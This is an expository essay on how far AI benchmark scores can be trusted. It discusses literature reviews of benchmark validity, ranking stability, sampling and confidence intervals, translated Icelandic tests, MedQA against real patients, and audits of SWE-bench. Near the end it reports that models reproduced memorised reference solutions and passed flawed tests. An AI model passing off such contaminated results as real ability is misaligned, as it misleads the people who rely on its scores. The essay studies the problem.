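
Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published by the end of 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed papers that didn't seem to introduce a benchmark for text or images, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

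One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as whether it defines what it measures. For 46 papers chosen at random, a second expert answered the same questions independently. The researchers measured agreement between the two with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of papers on which both reviewers gave the same answer and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Reviewers who picked answers blindly would average 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate, but some of the best-known results come from questions with much lower agreement.

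| Finding | Share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Defines its construct | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Definition is contested (among benchmarks with one) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
| Offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | none given |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |

### What the figures show

The first row is the least reliable. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed on whether it defined its construct 54% of the time. If each had said yes at random 78.2% of the time, they would have agreed about 66% of the time ($0.782^2 + 0.218^2$). Perhaps some reviewers accepted a phrase like "multi-step mathematical reasoning" as a definition and others wanted more. The true share could still be near 78%, since mistakes in both directions partly cancel, but the exact figure is uncertain.

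A definition counts as contested if the term has several competing meanings or no clear one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Anyone who wants to test harmlessness has to pick a meaning, so a contested definition isn't necessarily the benchmark's fault, and stating it at least lets readers disagree. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of benchmarks that have a definition that is also widely accepted, which is roughly 41%. This figure doesn't cover whether the items fit the definition.

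The 53.4% figure probably overstates how many benchmarks have been tested for validity. Reviewers counted any assessment of validity that a benchmark's creators presented, even a suggestion that the design captures what users want, which would hardly count as a test by the standards of the previous section. Bean and colleagues also found that 35.2% of papers compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar constructs. Such comparisons can provide convergent evidence, but they can be much looser than correlating the scores of many models.

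Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review report an uncertainty estimate, which is the clearest failing it found and the easiest to fix. Without an estimate, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is noise. Leaving out repeated runs is somewhat excusable because large models are expensive to run. Omitting the standard error is harder to excuse, since calculating it requires only the score and the number of items.

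The low share of real-world tasks is weaker evidence of a problem, because an artificial test can predict real performance well. Reviewers also found realism hard to judge, agreeing on this question for only 32% of the papers. Their answers to different questions seem inconsistent, since under 10% of benchmarks use complete real-world tasks but about a quarter count as realistic on another question.

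One result in the appendix is more favorable. Reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition in about 96% of cases, with high agreement (0.854). This makes it difficult to accept the harshest reading of the review, in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), that many benchmarks are "largely useless" and oversold because they systematically lack validity evidence. Missing evidence doesn't establish that a benchmark is useless, and most of these papers didn't oversell by their own definitions. Some of those definitions may be too broad, though, and a company can still use a carefully described benchmark to make a careless claim.

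Bean and colleagues are themselves more measured about GSM8K. They fault its creators for not analysing the models' errors and not keeping some test items secret. They still call it "generally valid" for grade-school maths, and object only to treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

### What the review leaves out

The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release on their own, although nearly half of the papers have at least one author from a company. A benchmark can become important without appearing at a conference, and such benchmarks may be better or worse than the reviewed ones.

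The review also gives every benchmark equal weight. Developers report scores on a small number of popular tests, while many of the 445 benchmarks have presumably had little use since publication. If the popular ones are better validated than average, the typical reported score has better evidence of validity behind it than the percentages suggest, but the review can't show whether they are.

The automatic screening matters less. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review. At that rate, the full review would be missing about 55 benchmarks, which would change the percentages noticeably only if those benchmarks were very different from the ones included. The 2024 cut-off is a bigger limitation, because the review contains no evidence on whether practice has improved since.

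### Two other reviews

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, looked at far fewer benchmarks but favoured ones that developers commonly report. They scored 24, including eight that aren't for large general-purpose models, against 46 criteria. The criteria came from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. Each criterion was worth up to 15 points, with 10 for partly meeting it. At least two team members scored each benchmark separately, then had to agree on the result.

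The average score was 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation, which covers things like working code and accessible test data. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper, and four more had one for only part of the results. Fourteen had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any report of uncertainty or statistical significance.

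MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, came last with 5.5 points, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0. The gap does not measure how much more valid GPQA is, because the criteria include commented code and a named contact person, and all of them count equally. Reuel and colleagues excluded construct validity because judging it would take experts in each subject. In a later talk, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel gave GPQA as an example of a widely used test that fails to measure what it is claimed to measure.

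A third review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), gathered about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking. The team, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started with well-cited critical papers, then followed their references and looked up later work that cited them. They kept only studies mainly about problems with benchmarks, so a study that found a benchmark sound was unlikely to be included. The review therefore can't show how common the problems are.

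No questionnaire about papers would catch every kind of validity problem. For example, one image model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but many of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model was detecting the drain. Performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. A reviewer reading the paper would have seen a clear definition and a realistic medical task, and might well have approved.

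All three reviews criticize benchmarks for vague concepts and unreported uncertainty. Bean and colleagues concentrate on the argument that leads from a construct to a score, and Reuel and colleagues mostly on whether outsiders can run and understand a benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues add commercial incentives and the question of whose values a benchmark reflects. The reviews are not fully independent, because Eriksson and colleagues cite BetterBench, the review by Reuel and colleagues, on missing scripts and unrepeated runs.

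The other two reviews collected their own data on uncertainty, and both results are bad. One found that 84% of benchmarks had no uncertainty estimate or statistical test, and Reuel and colleagues found 58%. Some difference is to be expected, because Reuel and colleagues also gave credit for repeated runs and looked at more popular benchmarks.

### Are rankings more trustworthy than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks but still thinks they have worked. He argues this in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay lists the usual complaints, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and he writes, "All of this is true." But competition on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs,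 was inseparable from the rise of deep neural networks in the 2010s. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

The field's progress while using benchmarks doesn't prove much by itself, and Hardt calls it an observation in hindsight. His scientific explanation is that benchmarks rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, summarised in Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old test almost always did best on the new one.

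It isn't mysterious that order can survive when scores don't. Take a test with two possible answers per item and suppose that a share $e$ of the answer key is wrong, at random. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ will then have an observed accuracy of

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

With 10% of the answer key wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 80% are measured as 82% and 74%. Both scores are too low and the gap is smaller, but the better model still leads. This holds whenever the key's error rate $e$ is below one half, provided the errors don't favour one model and there are enough items to detect the smaller gap.

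*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a more general result from Hardt's group. If annotators are unreliable and the aim is to compare models, it is best to collect one label per item, presumably because the money saved pays for more items. Someone who needs the true accuracy would want much cleaner labels.

The same group also tested whether the ImageNet ranking would hold on ImageNot, a dataset they built to match ImageNet in size and number of classes but to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. People had carefully curated ImageNet's pictures, whereas the researchers took ImageNot's from a noisy web crawl and chose them only by the text of their captions. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved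 on its predecessors by the same relative amount.

This replication is good evidence, and better than a fresh sample of similar photographs would provide. Campbell and Fiske would have approved of the deliberate change of material, although both datasets still test image classification. However, every design was trained on the same data before the comparison, so the finding is limited to a ranking of learning methods.

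### Does this hold for language models?

Different language models are trained on different data, and outsiders mostly don't know what the data are. Hardt says this threatens rankings too, because a worse model may have been trained more heavily for the test. Suppose that, without such training, model A would solve 80% of a certain kind of maths problem and model B 76%. B's developer then trains it on many similar exercises, which adds seven points on problems of this kind and nothing elsewhere. B now leads by 83 to 80. It will probably also lead on a fresh set of the same kind, since the extra training helps there too. So a replication like Recht's could succeed perfectly and still rank the model that is weaker at maths first.

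Hardt's remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can do it only with models they can train. The results show which model would do better after the same training, which is useful to a researcher comparing methods but less useful to a customer, who will use the model as it is sold.

Ranking models by their average rank across tasks also lets weak models change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models join the ranking, scoring below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, which takes its average to 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, though neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding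 weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular multi-task benchmarks in this way. Averaging percentages instead of ranks avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to tasks with widely spread scores.

Hardt therefore doesn't extend his claim about stable rankings to today's multi-task benchmarks. The evidence from the previous section is slightly more favorable to them, at least for capabilities. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, and in Zhu's data a plain average of eleven benchmarks predicted most of the variation in the twelfth. But those samples contain models of very different strength, and almost any sensible test can separate a tiny model from a huge one. A buyer usually chooses between two or three strong models, where the order is least certain. Koyejo cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of widely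 used benchmarks no longer separated the frontier models.

Even the rough ranking of models on safety benchmarks often fails to carry over, as Desai and colleagues found with refusal and bias benchmarks. The defence that benchmarks produce stable rankings therefore does not apply to these tests.

Better grading won't easily fix comparisons between the strongest models. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this bias statistically, using some human labels. But Hardt reports that when the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

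### What a correct ranking leaves open

A correct ranking of three models could reflect error rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, or of 20%, 30% and 40%. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know the actual error rates, and what sort of errors the models make, before it can decide whether to use any of them. The top model may not be good enough, or the third may be adequate and much cheaper.

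Koyejo compares the two uses of a score to a compass and a certificate. Developers need a compass, which tells them whether a change made the model better. They can tolerate a rough one because a wrong reading usually just wastes some training. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, so the level of the score must be meaningful. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) that fit this distinction. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress. People working on products and policy often thought benchmarks, including tests they had built themselves, were inadequate for real decisions.

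The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different uses of benchmarks. Hardt's evidence supports using benchmarks to rank models, while most of the critics' complaints are about using scores to certify what a model can do. But rankings can also be unreliable when some models have been better prepared for the test than others, or when scores are saturated. A benchmark's creators therefore have to show that its ranking stays the same under the changes that matter for the models in question. The ImageNet studies did this for image classifiers, but there is no similar general result for language models.

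Regulators are in the hardest position because they often have to act on evidence from before release or else wait for harm, while a company can try a system on a small scale before committing itself. Rules also tend to need thresholds. Eriksson and colleagues note, for example, that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A ranking can't supply a threshold, because some model always comes first, whether all of them are dangerous or none is. Putting a numerical threshold in a rule also gives developers a reason to aim for that number.

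In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht credits the ImageNet competition with the adoption of neural networks, but he doesn't think that success will be repeated with generative AI. He expects people to judge generative AI by whether they keep paying for it, and thinks no leaderboard will help. This seems about right for a programmer choosing a coding assistant, who will notice a bad one fairly quickly. It works less well for a patient whose doctor relies on a faulty summary, because the patient didn't choose the system and may never find out about the mistake.

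## How far does a result on a narrow dataset reach?

A benchmark score supports conclusions about the tasks its items represent, and those are often fewer than the benchmark's name suggests. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 50 questions about English tenancy agreements. That is decent evidence about how it handles other English tenancy agreements, weaker evidence about employment contracts, and weaker still about legal reasoning in general. How far the result generalizes depends on the number of questions, and even more on where they came from.

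### Ways of choosing items

In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In *random sampling*, the creator defines that set and picks items from it at random. In *targeted sampling*, the creator defines the set and picks items that cover its important parts. *Convenience sampling* means using whatever items are already at hand. At least 27% of the reviewed benchmarks used convenience sampling for some or all of their items.

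A benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a calculator-free exam with easy numbers, relies on convenience sampling. Adding another ten years of exam papers still wouldn't test arithmetic with large numbers, because those papers use easy numbers too.

Suppose an engineering firm wants to know how well a model would do the calculations its staff do, a tenth of which involve large numbers. It could draw 200 calculations at random from last year's records. About 20 of them would involve large numbers, even if nobody at the firm had thought about the size of numbers. But 20 is too few to measure that kind well. With targeted sampling the firm could pick 100 calculations of each kind. If the model got 95% of the small-number items and 60% of the large-number ones, its plain average would be 77.5%. Weighted by how often each kind occurs at the firm, its score would be

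$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%.$$

Both figures are correct, but only the weighted one describes the firm's work. Targeted sampling also misses differences that nobody thought of.

A firm can sample at random from its records, but nobody has a list of every task that calls for mathematical reasoning. Benchmark creators who sample at random therefore draw from a narrower source, such as informal passages in a database of academic papers, and their results apply to that source.

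### How wide should the interval be?

If the 50 questions about tenancy agreements are independent, the 95% interval around a score of 80% is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx \pm 11 \text{ points}.$$

But suppose there are only five agreements, with ten questions on each. A model that misreads one agreement will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the answers are not independent. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how much more alike the results are within a group than between groups. It is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if all ten answers about an agreement are always right or wrong together. With $m$ items per group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

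$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{2.8}$, to about ±19 points, and the 50 questions carry as much information as 18 independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 isn't extreme. At an average of 80%, it means the model's success rates on different agreements have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so success rates of 60% on one agreement and 95% on another would be unremarkable.

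Even ±19 points is too narrow, because five agreements give a poor estimate of how much agreements vary. The usual correction for so few groups replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the margin to about ±26 points and puts the upper limit above 100%. Five agreements are too few to conclude much about agreements in general.

The right interval also depends on the claim. If a landlord uses only these five agreements and wants to know how the model handles them, the variation between agreements is no longer a source of error. The interval is then about ±10 points, slightly narrower than the one for independent questions.

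Grouped items are common. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes a test of office tasks with 570 items made from only 19 templates, each filled in 30 times with different values. At a score of 80%, 570 independent items would give an interval of ±3.3 points. If items from the same template had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be ±8.6, and unlimited variants of each template would only reduce it to ±8.0. Narrowing it substantially would require more templates. Roig calculates intervals from repeated runs of the same suite, so they measure how stable a score is on these 19 templates, not how it might change with others.

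None of these intervals covers a kind of task that nobody sampled. Suppose tenancy agreements make up 60% of a law firm's contracts and the model's true success rate on them is exactly 80%. If $c$ is the share of the work that the benchmark covers and $p$ is the success rate there, the overall success rate $P$ satisfies

$$cp \le P \le cp + (1-c).$$

The model's overall score could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how it does on the other contracts. Ten thousand more questions about tenancy agreements would not narrow this range. The firm would have to test the model on other contracts or find evidence that models do about equally well on both kinds.

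### Can a finite dataset stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through oddly chosen rooms, including one for carrots, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

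Part of their argument applies to any dataset. Every dataset is finite, and somebody made it in a particular place from the material available. General language understanding has no such limits, so a dataset can't contain it, however many items are added.

GLUE's creators presented their set of English-language tasks as an evaluation of general language understanding, but they gathered 30 task proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing. ImageNet's creators claimed the most comprehensive coverage of the "image world", but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

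A finite dataset can still support general conclusions. An opinion poll of a thousand people can describe a country of millions fairly well, because the pollster has a definite population in mind and some way of drawing people from it. An objection that is much harder to answer is that it's unclear what GLUE's tasks are a sample of, since nobody can list the tasks that make up language understanding or decide how much each should count.

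Some evidence supports the reply that a model which does well on many dissimilar tasks will probably do well on the next one. Raji and colleagues themselves accept that a collection like GLUE can show that a model generalises across the tasks in it. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) also criticise general benchmarks in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, but they note that scores often predict scores on similar test sets for the same task. This pattern is regular enough that a model which breaks it may have seen the test items in training. Zhu was also able to predict scores on one benchmark from the average of the others.

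A broad set of tests can support a bounded claim, such as that a model does well on twenty named kinds of task, provided that the report gives each score separately. It can also support a prediction that one model will beat another on another similar task, at least if the gap between their scores is large. Even a narrow dataset can refute a sweeping claim, since a model that can't inflect Icelandic adjectives hasn't mastered every language.

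A model's average score on a set of tasks doesn't establish how well it will perform on a new kind of task. An average of 90% over twenty tasks doesn't guarantee 90%, or even 50%, on the twenty-first. The same accuracy can also be enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's remark that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for picking mushrooms to eat.

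Saxon and colleagues prefer tests with narrow, explicit limits. They discuss Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable for a discount that the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. A general benchmark would probably not have predicted this mistake. The airline could have tested for it by writing down its policies and having another model play difficult customers. A good score would then support the claim that the chatbot follows those policies with such customers, which is what the airline needed to know.

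### Icelandic tests made from English ones

Claims about what a model can do are often only about what it can do in English. An easy way to test other languages is to machine-translate English benchmarks or have a language model write the questions. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked how well this had worked for Icelandic. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, read about a tenth of each of 12 benchmarks, up to 250 items, and labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed.

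They found no valid items in a sample of 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. For machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% of the sampled items were valid. That sample had only 28 items, and the raters often disagreed about them, but if their labels are roughly right, the sample still makes it very unlikely that as much as a third of the full set is valid. By contrast, people translated and adapted the Icelandic version of WinoGrande, another commonsense test, and the sample from it contained no severely flawed items.

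Machine translations can vary widely in quality. Two leaderboards use different machine-translated versions of ARC, a set of science questions, and the raters found 20% of the items valid in one and 55% in the other. Datasets described as human-translated can also contain errors. The creators of Belebele, a reading test, say they used only expert translators, but in one Icelandic item the answer that should be the country Turkey is *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some of the translators used machine translation.

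The Icelandic HellaSwag has 9,368 items, so a model that scored 80% on it would have a 95% confidence interval of less than one percentage point either way. But the score would measure how well the model handles Icelandic badly translated from English, which few people need to know. Even a flawless translation would leave out much of what Icelanders know and ask about, because the questions were written for Americans.

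The study examined the test items but didn't measure how their flaws affect models' scores. A wrong answer key will distort a score, but a model may understand a clumsy translation and answer correctly. The findings are therefore a good reason to distrust these scores as evidence of how well models handle Icelandic, but they don't show how far off the scores are or whether a better test would rank the models differently.

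### Medical exams, patients and users

MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a tidy paragraph and includes the correct answer among the options. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each question to ten real cases from hospital records in which a doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the correct drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on the questions and the cases.

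| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases, exam question right | Patient cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the others, as explained below.

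Every model scored lower on the patient notes than on the exam, and the models' exam rankings did not predict their rankings on the notes. The rank correlation between the first two columns of figures is −0.04. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the patient notes, which partly explains its low score, but the correlation without GPT-4 is still only 0.12. However, seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and these models are old, with GPT-4 dating from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024.

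Alaa and colleagues also conclude that getting an exam question right is a poor guide to the matching patients. Their reason is that accuracy on those patients is only a little higher than accuracy on all patients. But "all patients" includes the same people, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If a model gets a share $m$ of the exam questions right, its accuracy on all the patients is

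$$A = m\alpha + (1-m)\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is its accuracy on patients whose exam question it got right and $\beta$ is its accuracy on the rest. The paper gives $A$, $m$ and $\alpha$, so one can solve for $\beta$. Provided that the figures all cover the same questions, five of the seven models did at least 17 points better on patients whose exam question they had answered correctly. MedQA therefore seems to carry real information about which facts a model knows. It's much less informative about how often the model will be right about patients, or which model will be right most often.

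Giving a model a doctor's notes is still quite different from letting a worried member of the public talk to it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested public use in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a description of symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and trusted health sites. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

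When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group was better than the people using models at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do.

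In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, users often failed to include it in their answers.

MedQA scores did not predict how well people did in the trial when they used the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the trial, and the models usually got at least 60% right, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real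 participants, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario had no relationship to that of the real participants.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, and the trial can't show whether the gap has closed. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe theirs better or worse. A newer model's MedQA score wouldn't resolve either uncertainty, because MedQA contains no users who forget to mention something.

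### Code that passes tests

Software benchmarks often take their tasks from real work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. But in the actual projects, a *maintainer* reviews each proposed change, or *pull request*, and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

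METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). It didn't tell them who or what had written the code. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some merely had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

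The size of the gap is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests. The 68% comes from only 47 reviews, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR leaves out of its calculation. Redoing the adjustment with 55% gives an average gap of about 16 points, and with 81% about 30. The AI-written changes also come in groups, like the questions about tenancy agreements, because several models attempted the same 95 problems. It is reassuring that a gap appears in all three projects, but three is a small sample of software projects.

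Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests, written to check one particular change, may be too strict to accept another solution that is just as good. METR looked for such cases among changes that had failed the tests and found them in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so lenient tests were the bigger problem in this sample.

METR's result shows that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model's first attempt would be good enough to merge on 60% of the problems. METR doesn't conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. Later models may also do better, since the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025.

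### Rewriting a headline

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. The company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", in a line quoted by Raji and colleagues. SuperGLUE had eight tasks, all in English. Four involved answering questions, two involved drawing inferences, one involved distinguishing the senses of a word, and one involved working out which words refer to the same thing.

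The dataset supports the claim that, after training on examples of each task, DeBERTa scored higher on average than a human comparison group on SuperGLUE's eight English-language tasks. The claim needs the words "on average" because the model could do worse than people on several of the tasks and still have the higher average.

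## What can a reader not know when the evaluation dataset is undisclosed?

Anyone can correct Microsoft's headline about DeBERTa, because the tasks in SuperGLUE are public. Suppose instead that a company reports that its new model scored "92% on our internal set of 200 coding tasks" and publishes nothing else about the set. A reader can work out that the model passed 184 tasks and that, if the tasks are independent, the 95% interval is about ±3.8 points. But the reader can't know whether the model really solved those 184 tasks, or what solving them would show about the model.

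### What the 92% leaves open

On a coding benchmark, the answer key usually consists of automated tests. If these are too lenient or too strict, they undermine even the modest claim that the model solved 92% of these particular tasks. Suppose the tests may give the wrong verdict on a share $b$ of the tasks and are right about the rest. If the reported score is $s$, the share that the model really solved, $T$, can be anywhere in the range

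$$\max(0,\, s-b) \le T \le \min(1,\, s+b).$$

With a score of 92% and $b = 0.3$, the range runs from 62% to 100%, which is far wider than the sampling error. A value of 0.3 is plausible because audits of well-known benchmarks have found faults on about that scale. The model failed only 16 tasks, so overly strict tests can have wrongly failed it on at most 16, but lenient tests could have wrongly passed it on many more.

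The reader can't infer that the model would solve about 92% of similar tasks without knowing how the company chose the 200. Suppose it started with 800 candidates, that its own model and a rival would each solve half, and that their successes are independent. Its model would then solve about 200 tasks that the rival fails. On a benchmark of only those tasks, the two models would score 100% and 0% despite being equally good. A milder version could happen without bad intent, for instance if engineers assumed that some tasks their model failed had faulty tests, and discarded them. Because they knew the selection rule, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) could object on these grounds in *Benchmarking is Broken* to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions whose organisers kept only those that five particular models had all failed. This puts the five at a disadvantage against any newer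 model.

The ±3.8 points may also be too narrow, because the 200 tasks could come from a few codebases, just as the 50 tenancy questions came from five agreements.

The score also doesn't show how well the model would do on similar tasks if it trained on close copies of the test tasks. This can happen even when the dataset is kept internal, because the same company trains the model and may have taken its training exercises and test tasks from the same codebases. With a public benchmark, outsiders can at least ask the model to recite a reference solution and compare its answer with the real one, but they can't make that comparison when the dataset is secret.

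A reader who can't see the dataset doesn't know what the tasks are or how hard they are, and a claim about capability, such as that the model codes like an experienced engineer, depends on both. A set of two hundred "coding tasks" could consist of one-line corrections or new features. A software firm deciding whether to buy the model also can't tell whether the tasks resemble its own work.

Other models' scores on the same dataset would give readers some idea of its difficulty. A score of 92% is unremarkable if every recent model scores between 90% and 95%, but impressive if the next best model scores 40%. Outsiders can't run other models on an undisclosed dataset. The company could publish its own comparison, but readers would then have to trust it to test its competitors' models fairly.

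The 92% figure may still be true, and it may be very useful to the company's engineers, who can look at the tasks. Outsiders have to take all these matters on trust, and published benchmarks suggest that even careful creators get some of them wrong.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was checked more than most benchmarks before its release. OpenAI made it in 2024 by filtering an older benchmark, SWE-bench, in which many problems were unfair. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the next year and a half, AI developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models.

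OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both.

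On 49 of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. On another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematics library and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

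The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set, which is still enough to matter for the highest scores. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, it was also likely to miss lenient tests, since models tend to pass problems with such tests. Lenient tests were the bigger problem in METR's sample.

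OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter of that name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they could reproduce about every problem in the set. Each could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

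### Outsiders and SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after that recommendation. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude, Anthropic's model. One task requires a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task took its tests from a version of the software in which an "is not one of" check wrongly behaved like "is one of", so correct code would fail. The author also noted that others had already documented the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

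The post relies heavily on Claude's judgement and gives no overall error rate, so it was modest evidence by itself. A commenter later reported an audit of the whole benchmark, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and said that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied when told.

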